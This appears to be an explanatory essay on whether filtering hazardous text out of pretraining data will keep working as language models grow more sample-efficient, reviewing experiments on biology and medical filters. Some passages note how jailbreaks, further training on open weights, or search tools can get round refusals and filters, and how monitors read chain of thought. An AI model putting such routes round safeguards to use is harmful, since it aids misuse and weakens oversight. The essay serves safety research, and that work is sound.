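# Human-Level Sample Efficiency and the Future of Filtering Training Data

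## What sample efficiency and data exclusion mean

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it gets nearly all of its knowledge from the text its developers train it on. A developer who does not want a model to know how to culture a dangerous pathogen can therefore remove the relevant text before training begins. Researchers call this data exclusion, or filtering. It works partly because current models need a great deal of text on a subject to become any good at it, so a filter that catches most of that text may leave too little to learn from. Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and people are far more sample-efficient than models.

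If a future model could learn a subject from one textbook, removing that subject from its training corpus might not keep the model ignorant of it. Much depends on how much text the filter misses and on what "learn from a textbook" means, since a model can take in a book in two different ways.

### How a model learns from text

Models read text in tokens, short strings of characters that average a little less than one English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model goes through a huge corpus and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its billions of internal numbers, also called weights) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. One full pass over the corpus is an epoch. Developers who run short of text can train for several epochs, although the model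 learns less from each repetition.

The loss is the model's average error in predicting each token, and lower is better. The error on one token is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the error is 0.69 if that probability was one in two and 2.3 if it was one in ten. In the setup of *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8. The best model in the paper's main experiment reached 3.37, roughly the loss of a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in 29.

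Loss falls as models grow and as they read more, and it falls regularly enough for researchers to write a formula for it, which they call a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this equation to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the entropy of text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for a model of limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks as D grows. Researchers find the constants A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to measured losses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives them as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7,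 a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28. The two exponents are small, so both penalties fall slowly. A training method with better sample efficiency would have a smaller B or a larger b.

The equation fits the runs it was based on better than it predicts larger ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, refitted it to the original data and got a good match. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute and predicted runs with up to fifty times as much, the match was worse, and increasingly so as the gap in compute grew. Calculations that extend the formula far beyond the models of 2022 therefore deserve some suspicion.

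### From-scratch, marginal and in-context learning

"Sample efficiency" can mean three things, and much of the disagreement about models comes from confusing them. From-scratch efficiency concerns how much data a learner needs in total, starting with no knowledge. Marginal efficiency concerns how much more data an already educated learner needs to master a new subject. In-context learning means that a model uses information in the prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights.

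Suppose someone took ten years and many failed dinners to learn to cook. They learned very inefficiently from scratch. Yet with a recipe for a dish they have never heard of, they will probably get it right the first time, because the recipe relies on skills they already have, such as making a roux, simmering, and judging when onions are done. Following the recipe doesn't make them a better cook, and they may need it again next month. Learning a whole new cuisine by heart would be marginal learning, and someone could be slow at that while following recipes perfectly well.

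A language model can likewise learn a word without retaining it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model could use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after a single definition in the prompt. The model does not retain the word because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, its parameters stay frozen after training, and most architectures have no editable long-term memory. Models are less efficient at learning words during training. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) calls current models inefficient word learners because their pretraining text exceeds any person's lifetime intake by four or five orders of magnitude and because they need many examples of each word. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) also describes models as much more efficient in context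 than in pretraining, though still well short of people.

Two recent essays reach nearly opposite conclusions because they do not keep these senses apart. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas a pretrained model needs practice material from hundreds of experts for each new skill. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), argues that most of the apparent inefficiency comes from comparing a blank network with a person who has had years of experience, and that a model that starts from good representations can adapt very quickly. The post's examples are a new notation, an unfamiliar programming interface and the house style of a codebase, all of which a model picks up from the prompt,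 while Patel is writing about skills that developers train into the weights. Both could be right about their own cases, but that would leave open how well an educated model learns from one more textbook in training.

### How a filter works

Developers want a model to lack dangerous knowledge, as well as to refuse requests for it, because users can bypass refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) and then get whatever the model knows. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can also train the safeguards away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that existing protections against such tampering fail within several hundred steps of further training, or fewer.

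*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple filter. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted a model without harmful knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a classifier, a small language model, on labelled examples to score how harmful a document is. They then scored the whole corpus and discarded every document above a chosen threshold (0.939 in the version they settled on). They topped up the remaining corpus to have as many examples as the unfiltered one, so that a smaller corpus could not explain a drop in the model's knowledge, and trained a new model on it from scratch.

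Running a classifier over hundreds of millions of documents is expensive, so O'Brien and colleagues first screened them with a simple word search for terms such as "pathogen". Only documents containing two or more of these terms went on to the classifier. The word search alone cleared over 91 percent of the pretraining documents. The classifier used an estimated 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model.

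Any such filter removes some harmless text and lets some unwanted text through. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of a million deal with the hazardous subject, and that a filter removes 1,500 documents, 900 of them hazardous. Its recall, the share of the unwanted text that it removes, is 90 percent. Its precision, the share of the removed text that was unwanted, is 60 percent. The model loses 600 harmless documents that it might have learned from, and it trains on the 100 hazardous documents that the filter missed, which are the residual text.

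Lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces precision, and only a better classifier improves both. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much. Their strictest version removed any document with two blocked terms without checking it with the classifier, and it excluded 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.

Recall is also harder to measure than its definition suggests, because somebody has to know which documents are hazardous. Chen and colleagues had no labelled collection, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless documents. A large model with written instructions classified these best, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.94 for the small classifier. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. But when they added the large model as a second stage behind the small one, the filter failed to reduce the trained model's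 harmful knowledge and even slightly raised the model's score on it. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer who reports 95 percent recall on a test set may therefore have much lower recall on the actual corpus.

The classifier can judge individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) scored each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then either replaced the flagged tokens with a placeholder or left them readable but did not train the model to predict them. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the forget domain, meaning the subject a model is meant not to learn. The retain domain, meaning the subjects it is meant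 to keep, included the neighbouring subject of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did. This would be expected if much of the unwanted text sits in short passages inside otherwise harmless documents.

Such passages can teach a model more than their length suggests. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model that was trained on English documents with occasional French phrases and could still produce some basic French. They also note that their classifier detects text *about* medicine, while the ideal filter would remove any text that makes a model *better* at medicine, some of which may not look medical.

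Marginal efficiency is how much an already trained model learns from a small amount of text on a new subject. It matters for filtering because filters miss some documents, and a large model has usually been trained on a great deal of text about other subjects by the time it is trained on one of them. From-scratch efficiency is a poor guide to how much the model will learn from this residual text. How much residual text is acceptable for a given model is a separate calculation.

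Filtering the training corpus does not affect a textbook placed in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the O'Brien experiments by EleutherAI, which co-ran them, describes a direct test. The researchers had a language model write multiple-choice questions from abstracts of biology papers related to biological weapons. A filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but with the abstract in the prompt it did nearly as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. The abstracts contained the answers, so the test measured reading more than mastery of a subject, but it does show that excluding data from training leaves in-context learning largely intact.

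### Filtering for hazard and filtering for quality

Developers do most of their filtering to get a better model for their money, not to remove dangerous material. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a main source of pretraining text, is full of spam, boilerplate and broken pages, and developers discard most of it. Mohri and colleagues tested several standard filters on a sample of it. A filter that keeps only English left 28.2 percent of the text. A complete pipeline, which also removes repetitive pages and duplicates and keeps only documents that a classifier rates highly, left 2.1 percent.

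Researchers disagree about whether quality filtering has a future. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, large enough models, trained for long enough, did better on the raw sample than on any of five filtered versions. They predict that the same may hold for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens at around 10^30 arithmetic operations of training, but they extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, researchers at Apple found that up to ten epochs on a heavily filtered corpus can beat a single pass over a corpus ten times as large, and they conclude that filtering still matters. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Apple comparison gave the larger corpus only one pass, while Mohri and colleagues let every version repeat for as long as it helped.

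Neither result is an argument against filtering for hazard, which aims to make a model worse at something. The two kinds of filter also differ in how much their errors matter. If a quality filter misses a page of junk, it does little harm to a large model. When Mohri and colleagues added web documents with scrambled words to the training data, a model of 330 million parameters, given enough training, usually reached a lower loss than it did on the original sample alone. They suggest that a large enough model can use the fact that words like "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a scrambled page. This helps when data is scarce, but it also suggests that a model may learn from fragments that a hazard filter misses, although the experiment measured general prediction and no dangerous skill.

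If developers give up quality filters, they will also have more text to screen for hazards. Rathi and Radford ran their hazard filters on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web text. On the figures above, a developer who trained on the raw crawl would have to screen about fifty times as much text as one who screens only what the full quality pipeline keeps.

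## The view that efficient learners will make filtering obsolete

BenMoshe's *On excluding dangerous information from training* (2023) argues for keeping offensive cybersecurity and the making of lethal pathogens out of training corpora. The argument depends partly on models needing many examples to learn. BenMoshe expected a small classifier to find most of the relevant text easily, since exploits, hacking tools and known vulnerabilities have their own names. The classifier would miss some of it, but because models' sample efficiency was "very low at the present", BenMoshe thought that filtering with a moderately low miss rate would still weaken a model's hacking considerably.

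The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for a more efficient learner, which may need only the few documents that the filter missed. BenMoshe also granted that a model could regain the knowledge without any missed documents, by reading about the subject while it works or by inventing the techniques itself. Both seemed further off than the point at which models would become dangerous for other reasons, so exclusion would help for a while, though BenMoshe did not claim that it would do much about superintelligence. People who expect filtering to become obsolete can accept nearly all of this and still think that filtering will soon stop helping.

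### How much text a filter may miss

Suppose a corpus holds H tokens on a hazardous subject and a learner needs n tokens to master it. A filter with recall r leaves (1 − r) × H tokens in the corpus. The model stays ignorant only if this remainder is smaller than n, which means that the filter needs a recall of at least

r = 1 − n/H

The table shows this calculation for three imaginary learners. The first needs 10 million tokens, the second a single textbook of 300,000 tokens, and the third 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long article. All the numbers are illustrative.

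| Tokens the learner needs (n) | Recall needed if H is 100 million | Recall needed if H is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 90% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.999% |

A filter with 95 percent recall on the smaller corpus leaves 5 million tokens. That is half of what the first learner needs, and about seventeen textbooks for the second. The problem grows with corpus size (last column), because the same recall leaves more text while the learner needs no more than before.

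Developers would also struggle to confirm that they had reached such figures. In a test set of 1,000 hazardous documents, a filter with 99.7 percent recall misses about three and a filter with 99.5 percent recall misses about five, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet on the smaller corpus the second filter leaves 500,000 tokens, which is more than the textbook learner needs. Existing classifiers are some way from this standard. The best token classifier that Rathi and Radford built disagreed with its reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens. This figure includes false alarms as well as misses, and the reference labels are noisy, so it doesn't imply a recall of 89 percent. But when they deliberately corrupted the classifier's labels, even a small increase in error made filtering much less effective.

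The formula makes two assumptions that are not quite true. One is that all missed text is equally useful. A classifier might mostly miss passing mentions in news stories, which teach very little, and in that case a lower recall would be enough. It might also miss the most instructive passages, which may not look related to the subject. Ten pages of a working laboratory protocol could be more useful than a thousand pages on the history of arms control.

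The formula also assumes that a model is harmless until it reaches a threshold of mastery. Real learning is more gradual, and a model trained on half the tokens it needs will have learned something. The simplification is perhaps not too bad for weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, places most of the risk in help with long, failure-prone processes that require much skill. Single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, matter much less. A model with patchy knowledge might supply many such facts and still fail to guide a novice through the difficult steps.

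The value of n depends on marginal efficiency as well as the subject, and it should fall as models know more of the neighbouring science. The same filter on the same corpus may therefore have adequate recall for one generation of models but not for the next.

Rathi and Radford raise this possibility even though, in their experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, up to the largest they trained, at 1.8 billion parameters. They suggest that the trend might eventually reverse, which they call "U-shaped" scaling. A filtered model's hazardous ability, relative to that of an unfiltered model of the same size, would fall at first as models grew and later rise again. Large enough models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slipped through the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool gives them. Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models of more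 than 7 billion parameters to test this.

The recall formula shows how such a turn could happen. A filter with 95 percent recall leaves 5 million of 100 million tokens. The filter works as long as each new model needs more than 5 million, and its measured effect may even grow, because unfiltered models make increasingly good use of the full 100 million. It fails once a model needs only 4 million. If the threshold were sharp, experiments on earlier models would not have shown that this was coming. Since learning is gradual, however, filtered models would probably start to catch up some time before that, and a developer who tested for it could notice. Rathi and Radford did not observe an upturn, so for now it remains a conjecture. But a good result at 1.8 billion parameters is weak evidence against it, because the conjecture also predicts good results at small sizes.

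### Inference and search

Even if a filter catches everything, a capable model might still work out the missing knowledge from the text that remains. In a forum discussion of filtering, one commenter pointed out that people invented every existing dangerous technology at least once without a text to learn it from, so a model that reasons well enough from general science could in principle do the same. Another participant objected that there seemed to be no evidence for the related claim that better generalisation will let models fill in what a filter removed. The reply was that a good argument is a kind of evidence, which is fair, but the argument doesn't establish how capable the model would have to be. The inventors also had laboratories, and reasoning can't determine which of several culture conditions works if finding out requires an experiment. The idea could be tested on a harmless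 subject by removing it from the training data, keeping neighbouring subjects, and checking whether the missing ability returns as models grow. Rathi and Radford's work on medicine comes close to such a test, and their filtered models stayed near chance on medical examinations while keeping most of their biology. Those models were small, so the evidence neither supports nor excludes the possibility that a capable model could infer the missing knowledge from permitted text.

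Search is a more immediate problem. Filtering leaves in-context learning largely intact, so a model with a search engine may be able to find and use the documents that its developer removed from the training data.

BenMoshe expected models that are independent enough to arrive relatively late. By May 2025, Anthropic was already giving Claude Opus 4 search and research tools in tests of its knowledge of biological weapons, according to the model's system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). The company wanted to know whether the model could significantly help people who have basic technical training, and it counted help that depended on tools. A filtered model would have to pass the same kind of test with web access.

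The system card also describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63 percent. The public web was evidently not enough for most of them. The model may have supplied knowledge from its training, or it may have been better than the participants at finding and understanding sources. Because participants could use the model's research tools, the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. Filtering would remove only the knowledge from training. A developer could learn a lot by repeating the trial with a filtered model.

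### Why Anthropic judged filtering a poor fit

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided against relying on filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged that no one can extract what a model never learned, whether by jailbreaking it or by stealing its weights. But removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on the model's abilities, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that further research could have improved these results, but that success would probably have required removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make models much less useful to scientists. Anthropic was not sure that the reduction in risk would justify this loss.

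Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering, but it did not give enough assurance against misuse. The company relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, language models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic can update these when somebody finds a new jailbreak, whereas changing a pretraining filter means retraining the model. Wei still thought filtering might suit subjects with few legitimate uses, or research papers on methods for controlling AI systems.

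Only the last of these reasons is about learning from little data, and that learning happens in the prompt. Narrow filtering may have had little effect because the filter left too much relevant text, because the model inferred what was missing, or because the tests depended on general biology that nobody had tried to remove. Wei's account doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it is consistent with the idea that models already learn from the little text that filters miss, but doesn't prove it.

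In Anthropic's published experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a medium-sized model with and without their filter and gave both versions multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The filter reduced accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent, and caused no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. They present this as a success, a 33 percent reduction relative to the random baseline, but it also means that the model kept two thirds of its margin over guessing. The unfiltered model was less than nine points above chance, so there was not much hazardous ability to remove, and the result is weak evidence of what the same filter would do to a far larger model. They also found that filtering too aggressively hurts chemistry and biology first. This fits Wei's view of which abilities filtering harms and goes against BenMoshe's expectation that dangerous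 knowledge would prove narrow and self-contained, though BenMoshe was writing mainly about hacking and claimed no expertise in biology.

Anthropic's other documents are consistent with Wei's account. The 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 maps the company's deployment measures onto the requirements of its safety standard. It lists classifiers, monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and access controls, all of which act on a finished model. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes the data cleaning for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, only in general terms, as methods "including deduplication and classification". It discusses protection against chemical and biological misuse separately, as something it deploys with the model. The description of data cleaning is too general to rule out a hazard filter, but it gives no sign that Anthropic depends on one.

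Another objection to filtering is that it yields one model with one fixed set of abilities. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post on joint work with AE Studio, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. A developer who wanted a version with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for everybody else would have to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the largest sizes. The post instead proposes a method called GRAM, which adds a separate group of artificial neurons to the model for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology group changes, and the developer can later delete that group or keep it. In one experiment with four subjects, a single training run produced sixteen possible configurations.

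GRAM still needs someone to label the virology text. Rathi and Radford note that methods of this family may tolerate imperfect labels, because the model may learn to direct similar unlabelled text to the right part of itself. That would help with residual text but not with search, since a model without its virology group can still read a virology paper. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its released models and says it may never do so. It also acknowledges that some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

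OpenAI has made a different choice, so Anthropic's judgement is at least not the settled view of the industry. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anybody can download. The company filtered that model's training data for hazardous biology, reusing filters from GPT-4o, a closed model. A researcher complained to Fortune that companies are too secretive for outsiders to know how much of this filtering they do.

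### What the critics of Wei's account reply

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of the *Deep Ignorance* paper, welcomed Wei's statement but did not think it should change anyone's mind about filtering. Anthropic had published no data from the work Wei described. O'Brien wanted to know whether the company had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages, whether it had tested textbook knowledge or practical tasks, how much knowledge of neighbouring science the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether it had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. These details can change the result. O'Brien's own team found that replacing the removed documents with extra text on general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A developer who skipped this step might greatly overestimate how much scientific knowledge a model has to lose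 through filtering.

O'Brien also questioned how many users need the knowledge. If a few scientists benefit from it and the danger comes from the general public, a developer could train one filtered model for nearly everybody, then continue training a copy on the removed text and offer that copy only to registered biologists. This would avoid paying for two complete training runs. Rathi and Radford make a similar suggestion, and expect that adding the knowledge back would cost the developer fairly little but would still be expensive for an attacker.

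None of this deals with search, and a forum commenter extended Wei's point about tools into a more general argument against filtering. Even if a perfect filter kept everything dangerous out of the weights and left everything harmless in, the model could still look up the dangerous material. To prevent that, the developer must either train the model not to do so or monitor its work. But training and monitoring that can stop a model from using what it reads should also stop it from using what it remembers, which would make the filter redundant.

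The argument works only if the other safeguards are close to perfect. A monitor that catches most misuse will do better if the misuse is also harder to carry out or easier to see, and Rathi and Radford give a reason to expect that filtering makes it easier to see. A model without stored knowledge of a subject has to reason through the task at length in its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. This gives a monitor much more to judge than a single question and a fluent reply. For this reason, they think filtering would remain useful even if their U-shaped curve turned out to be real. This assumes that the developer can read the chain of thought.

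The developer of an open-weight model, however, cannot monitor it, because it runs on the user's own computer, and the user can train away its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with the leading closed models, which users mostly reach through a company's servers. In O'Brien's view, debates about filtering's harm to science make sense for a model like Claude only because Claude has other safeguards. Developers of open-weight models have few other safeguards that an attacker cannot remove, so a filter that would be redundant at Anthropic might be the main protection for their models.

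An efficient learner would weaken this protection too. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on text they choose. Such an attacker is not limited to what the original filter missed, so only n matters, not the filter's recall. If the model needs 10 million tokens to master the subject, the attacker has to collect a small library and pay for the training, whereas one textbook is enough if it needs 300,000.

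## The view that filtering grows stronger as models grow

Rathi and Radford found that the gap in medical ability between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, over a thirtyfold range. Filters might be expected to have less effect on larger models, which learn more from a given amount of text. If the trend continues, filtering would hold back the most capable models more than any others. But the result compares filtered models with unfiltered ones, and a filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size while still improving as both grow.

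### Removing medicine from the corpus

Rathi and Radford trained four series of models from scratch, with sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One series used the whole corpus. Another used the corpus without the documents that a classifier judged to be medical. The other two used the two kinds of token filtering, loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens visible to the model, and removal, which replaces them with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact, so the harmless words around a medical term have coherent context, but the model may still learn some medicine from the visible tokens. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

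Text counted as medical if it could be useful in a clinic. The filter therefore removed text on symptoms, drugs, physiology and virology, and kept text on psychology, public health and non-medical genetics.

Labelled tokens are harder to find than labelled documents, so Rathi and Radford derived their labels from the internal activity of an existing language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 features that respond to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not just "catheter". Labelling the entire corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample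 and trained a much smaller classifier on it.

The document classifier was more accurate at its own task than the token classifier (an F1 score of 0.94 against 0.89), but it made the worse filter. Only about half of the tokens in the 18 percent of documents it flagged were medical, and only about 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore removes a lot of harmless text and leaves medical text in many of the documents it keeps.

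Rathi and Radford also asked the largest models ordinary health questions and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the answers. The models trained with token filtering were correct ten to twenty times less often than the unfiltered one (the paper gives both figures). Asked how adults get botulism, the loss-masking model replied that bullying, peer pressure and social media can contribute. The document-filtered model named the wrong bacteria but connected the illness with contaminated food.

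### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford compare filters across model sizes using compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical papers. They estimate the latter from the curve for the unfiltered series. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

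These ratios can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, following the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. They seem to have used about 20 tokens per parameter, since they describe 4.8 billion tokens as four times the recommended amount for a model of 61 million parameters. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so under this recipe it grows with the square of model size. Dividing the computation by 7,000 therefore divides the model size by about 84, from 1.8 billion parameters to about 22 million.

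The filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters trained on about 430 million tokens instead of 36 billion. Judging by the dimensions of the paper's other models, a model that small would have about three layers, while the largest has 32. The same calculation for document filtering gives about 330 million parameters, so it impairs prediction of medical text much less.

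The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it appears because it relies on extrapolation. It assumes a match with an unfiltered model of 22 million parameters, but the smallest one in the series has 61 million and used about 900 times less computation than the largest. A safer conclusion is that the filtered model of 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model one thirtieth of its size, which is still a large effect.

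Rathi and Radford also point out that loss somewhat overstates the effect of token filtering, because the filter acts directly on which tokens the model trains to predict. Exams and written answers are fairer tests, but the smaller models did too poorly on these even without filtering, so Rathi and Radford could use them only at 1.8 billion parameters. The evidence that filtering gets stronger as models grow therefore consists only of loss measurements.

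The slowdown grows because filtered models improve more slowly at medicine. Suppose that the medical loss of unfiltered models follows K/C^p, and that of filtered models M/C^q, where K and M are constants. Rathi and Radford found that the exponent is smaller for filtered models, so q is less than p. Setting the two losses equal gives

C′ ∝ C^(q/p)  and  C/C′ ∝ C^(1 − q/p)

Both quantities increase with C. If q were half of p, for example, a hundred times more computation would make both the slowdown and C′ ten times larger. The filtered model would fall further behind its unfiltered twin but still get better at medicine.

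For safety, C′ matters more than the slowdown, because someone who wants help with a weapon benefits from what the model can do, regardless of what an unfiltered version could have done. How long the protection lasts depends heavily on q/p. If the ratio is 0.5, a filtered model would need 49 million times the computation used for the 1.8-billion-parameter filtered model to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model of that size. If it is 0.8, the filtered model would need only about 64,000 times as much. These ratios are illustrative, and both calculations assume that the curves stay straight far beyond the measured range, an assumption that U-shaped scaling calls into question.

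### How good the classifier has to be

Rathi and Radford simulated worse classifiers by flipping each decision of their best one with a chosen probability, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Flipping one decision in twenty raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent, and changes of this size sharply reduced the compute slowdown. Additional errors made much less difference once the classifier was poor.

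Filtering therefore helps mostly when the classifier is good, and a developer who wants an effect like the one at 1.8 billion parameters probably needs a classifier about as good as Rathi and Radford's. Such a classifier may be difficult to build for real hazards. Rathi and Radford took their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they acknowledge that this advantage shrinks as the trained models grow. A company training the world's most capable model has no better model to label its corpus.

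Rathi and Radford have a partial answer. They trained a small, weak classifier, used it to label more text, and trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was better than the small one at labelling tokens but worse at labelling documents. A token classifier trained on coarse labels for whole sentences or documents also worked nearly as well as one trained on precise labels. They also found that a stricter threshold can make up for a bad classifier if the model is large enough, although this removes more harmless text.

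Random flips probably do not imitate real mistakes well. They leave isolated medical words all over the corpus, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of passage every time, which could leave one coherent part of the subject intact. Two classifiers with the same error rate might therefore leave very different amounts of usable knowledge.

Another of Rathi and Radford's experiments gives more direct evidence about residual text. They trained models without a filter at first and turned on loss masking partway through. Waiting until training was 40 percent complete made filtering about ten times less effective. This resembles a filter that misses 40 percent of the medical text, except that all the missed text comes early. The model still learned medicine less well than an unfiltered one, so at these sizes a filter can miss a good deal of text and still have some effect.

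### Filtering for biological hazards

O'Brien and colleagues worked at a larger scale and on a subject much closer to real danger. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning the background science needed to make a biological weapon. This knowledge is harmless in itself, so researchers can use it as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and publish their results.

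The word list in their filter contained 6,178 terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers. In tests, the list caught 98 percent of the unwanted documents, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were unwanted, depending on the test set. The classifier was meant to identify the harmless documents among those flagged so they could be kept. Filtering the whole corpus took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

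The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has four options per question, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46 percent. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a completion version, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer. Chance is 25 percent in both versions.

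The table shows accuracy in percent for the unfiltered model and two filtered ones. The strict filter removes everything the word list flags. The mixed filter does the same for most of training, but for the last 50 billion tokens the classifier determines what is removed. The lower four rows are tests of general ability.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology proxy, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
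| Biology proxy, completion | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (reading a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

On the completion test, the filtered models scored at or near chance. They scored somewhat further above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because test-taking skill still helps with the remaining questions. General ability hardly changed. The seven-point gain on LAMBADA has no obvious connection with biology, which suggests that differences of a few points between single training runs shouldn't be given much weight.

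The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues continued training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about the excluded subject, some of it repeated. Their scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on unrelated text also undid those safeguards, but the filtered models learned nothing about the subject from it. EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness because it does not expect a filtered model to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

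This gives a rough idea of n, the number of tokens a learner needs to master a subject. The textbook learner in the earlier table needed 300,000 tokens, and these models had not fully caught up after a thousand times as many. A filter with 98 percent recall could easily be good enough for such a slow learner. But the models were small, and their makers say they were not competitive with other open models of their size, so a leading model might have a far smaller n.

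Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter cut the model's margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Each score has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, and if that is one standard error, the true reduction could be between about 22 and 44 percent.

By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filtering removed 42 to 50 percent of the margin on multiple choice and nearly all of it on the completion test. Chen and colleagues took their questions from the same family of tests but do not mention removing those that a model can guess from the options, so part of the margin their filtered model kept may have come from guessing rather than knowledge of weapons. The comparison is also rough because the filters and corpora differed.

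Neither team varied the size of its models. Their experiments show that filtering can work on hazardous subjects, but provide no evidence that it works better on larger models. O'Brien and colleagues list scaling trends as a topic for future research.

### Filtered protein models

Protein language models provide more evidence about size. They learn to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences, much as ordinary language models predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. A public database lists the organism each protein comes from, so they could remove the viral proteins far more cleanly than anyone can remove unwanted text from web data.

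Filtering had a larger effect with each increase in model size, and it left the models' ability with non-viral proteins nearly unchanged. All the protein models trained on the same amount of data, so the trend in them doesn't depend on larger models training on more. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, by contrast, size and data grew together, and the largest models trained on thirty times as much text as the smallest. Maiwald and colleagues also note that Roland and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

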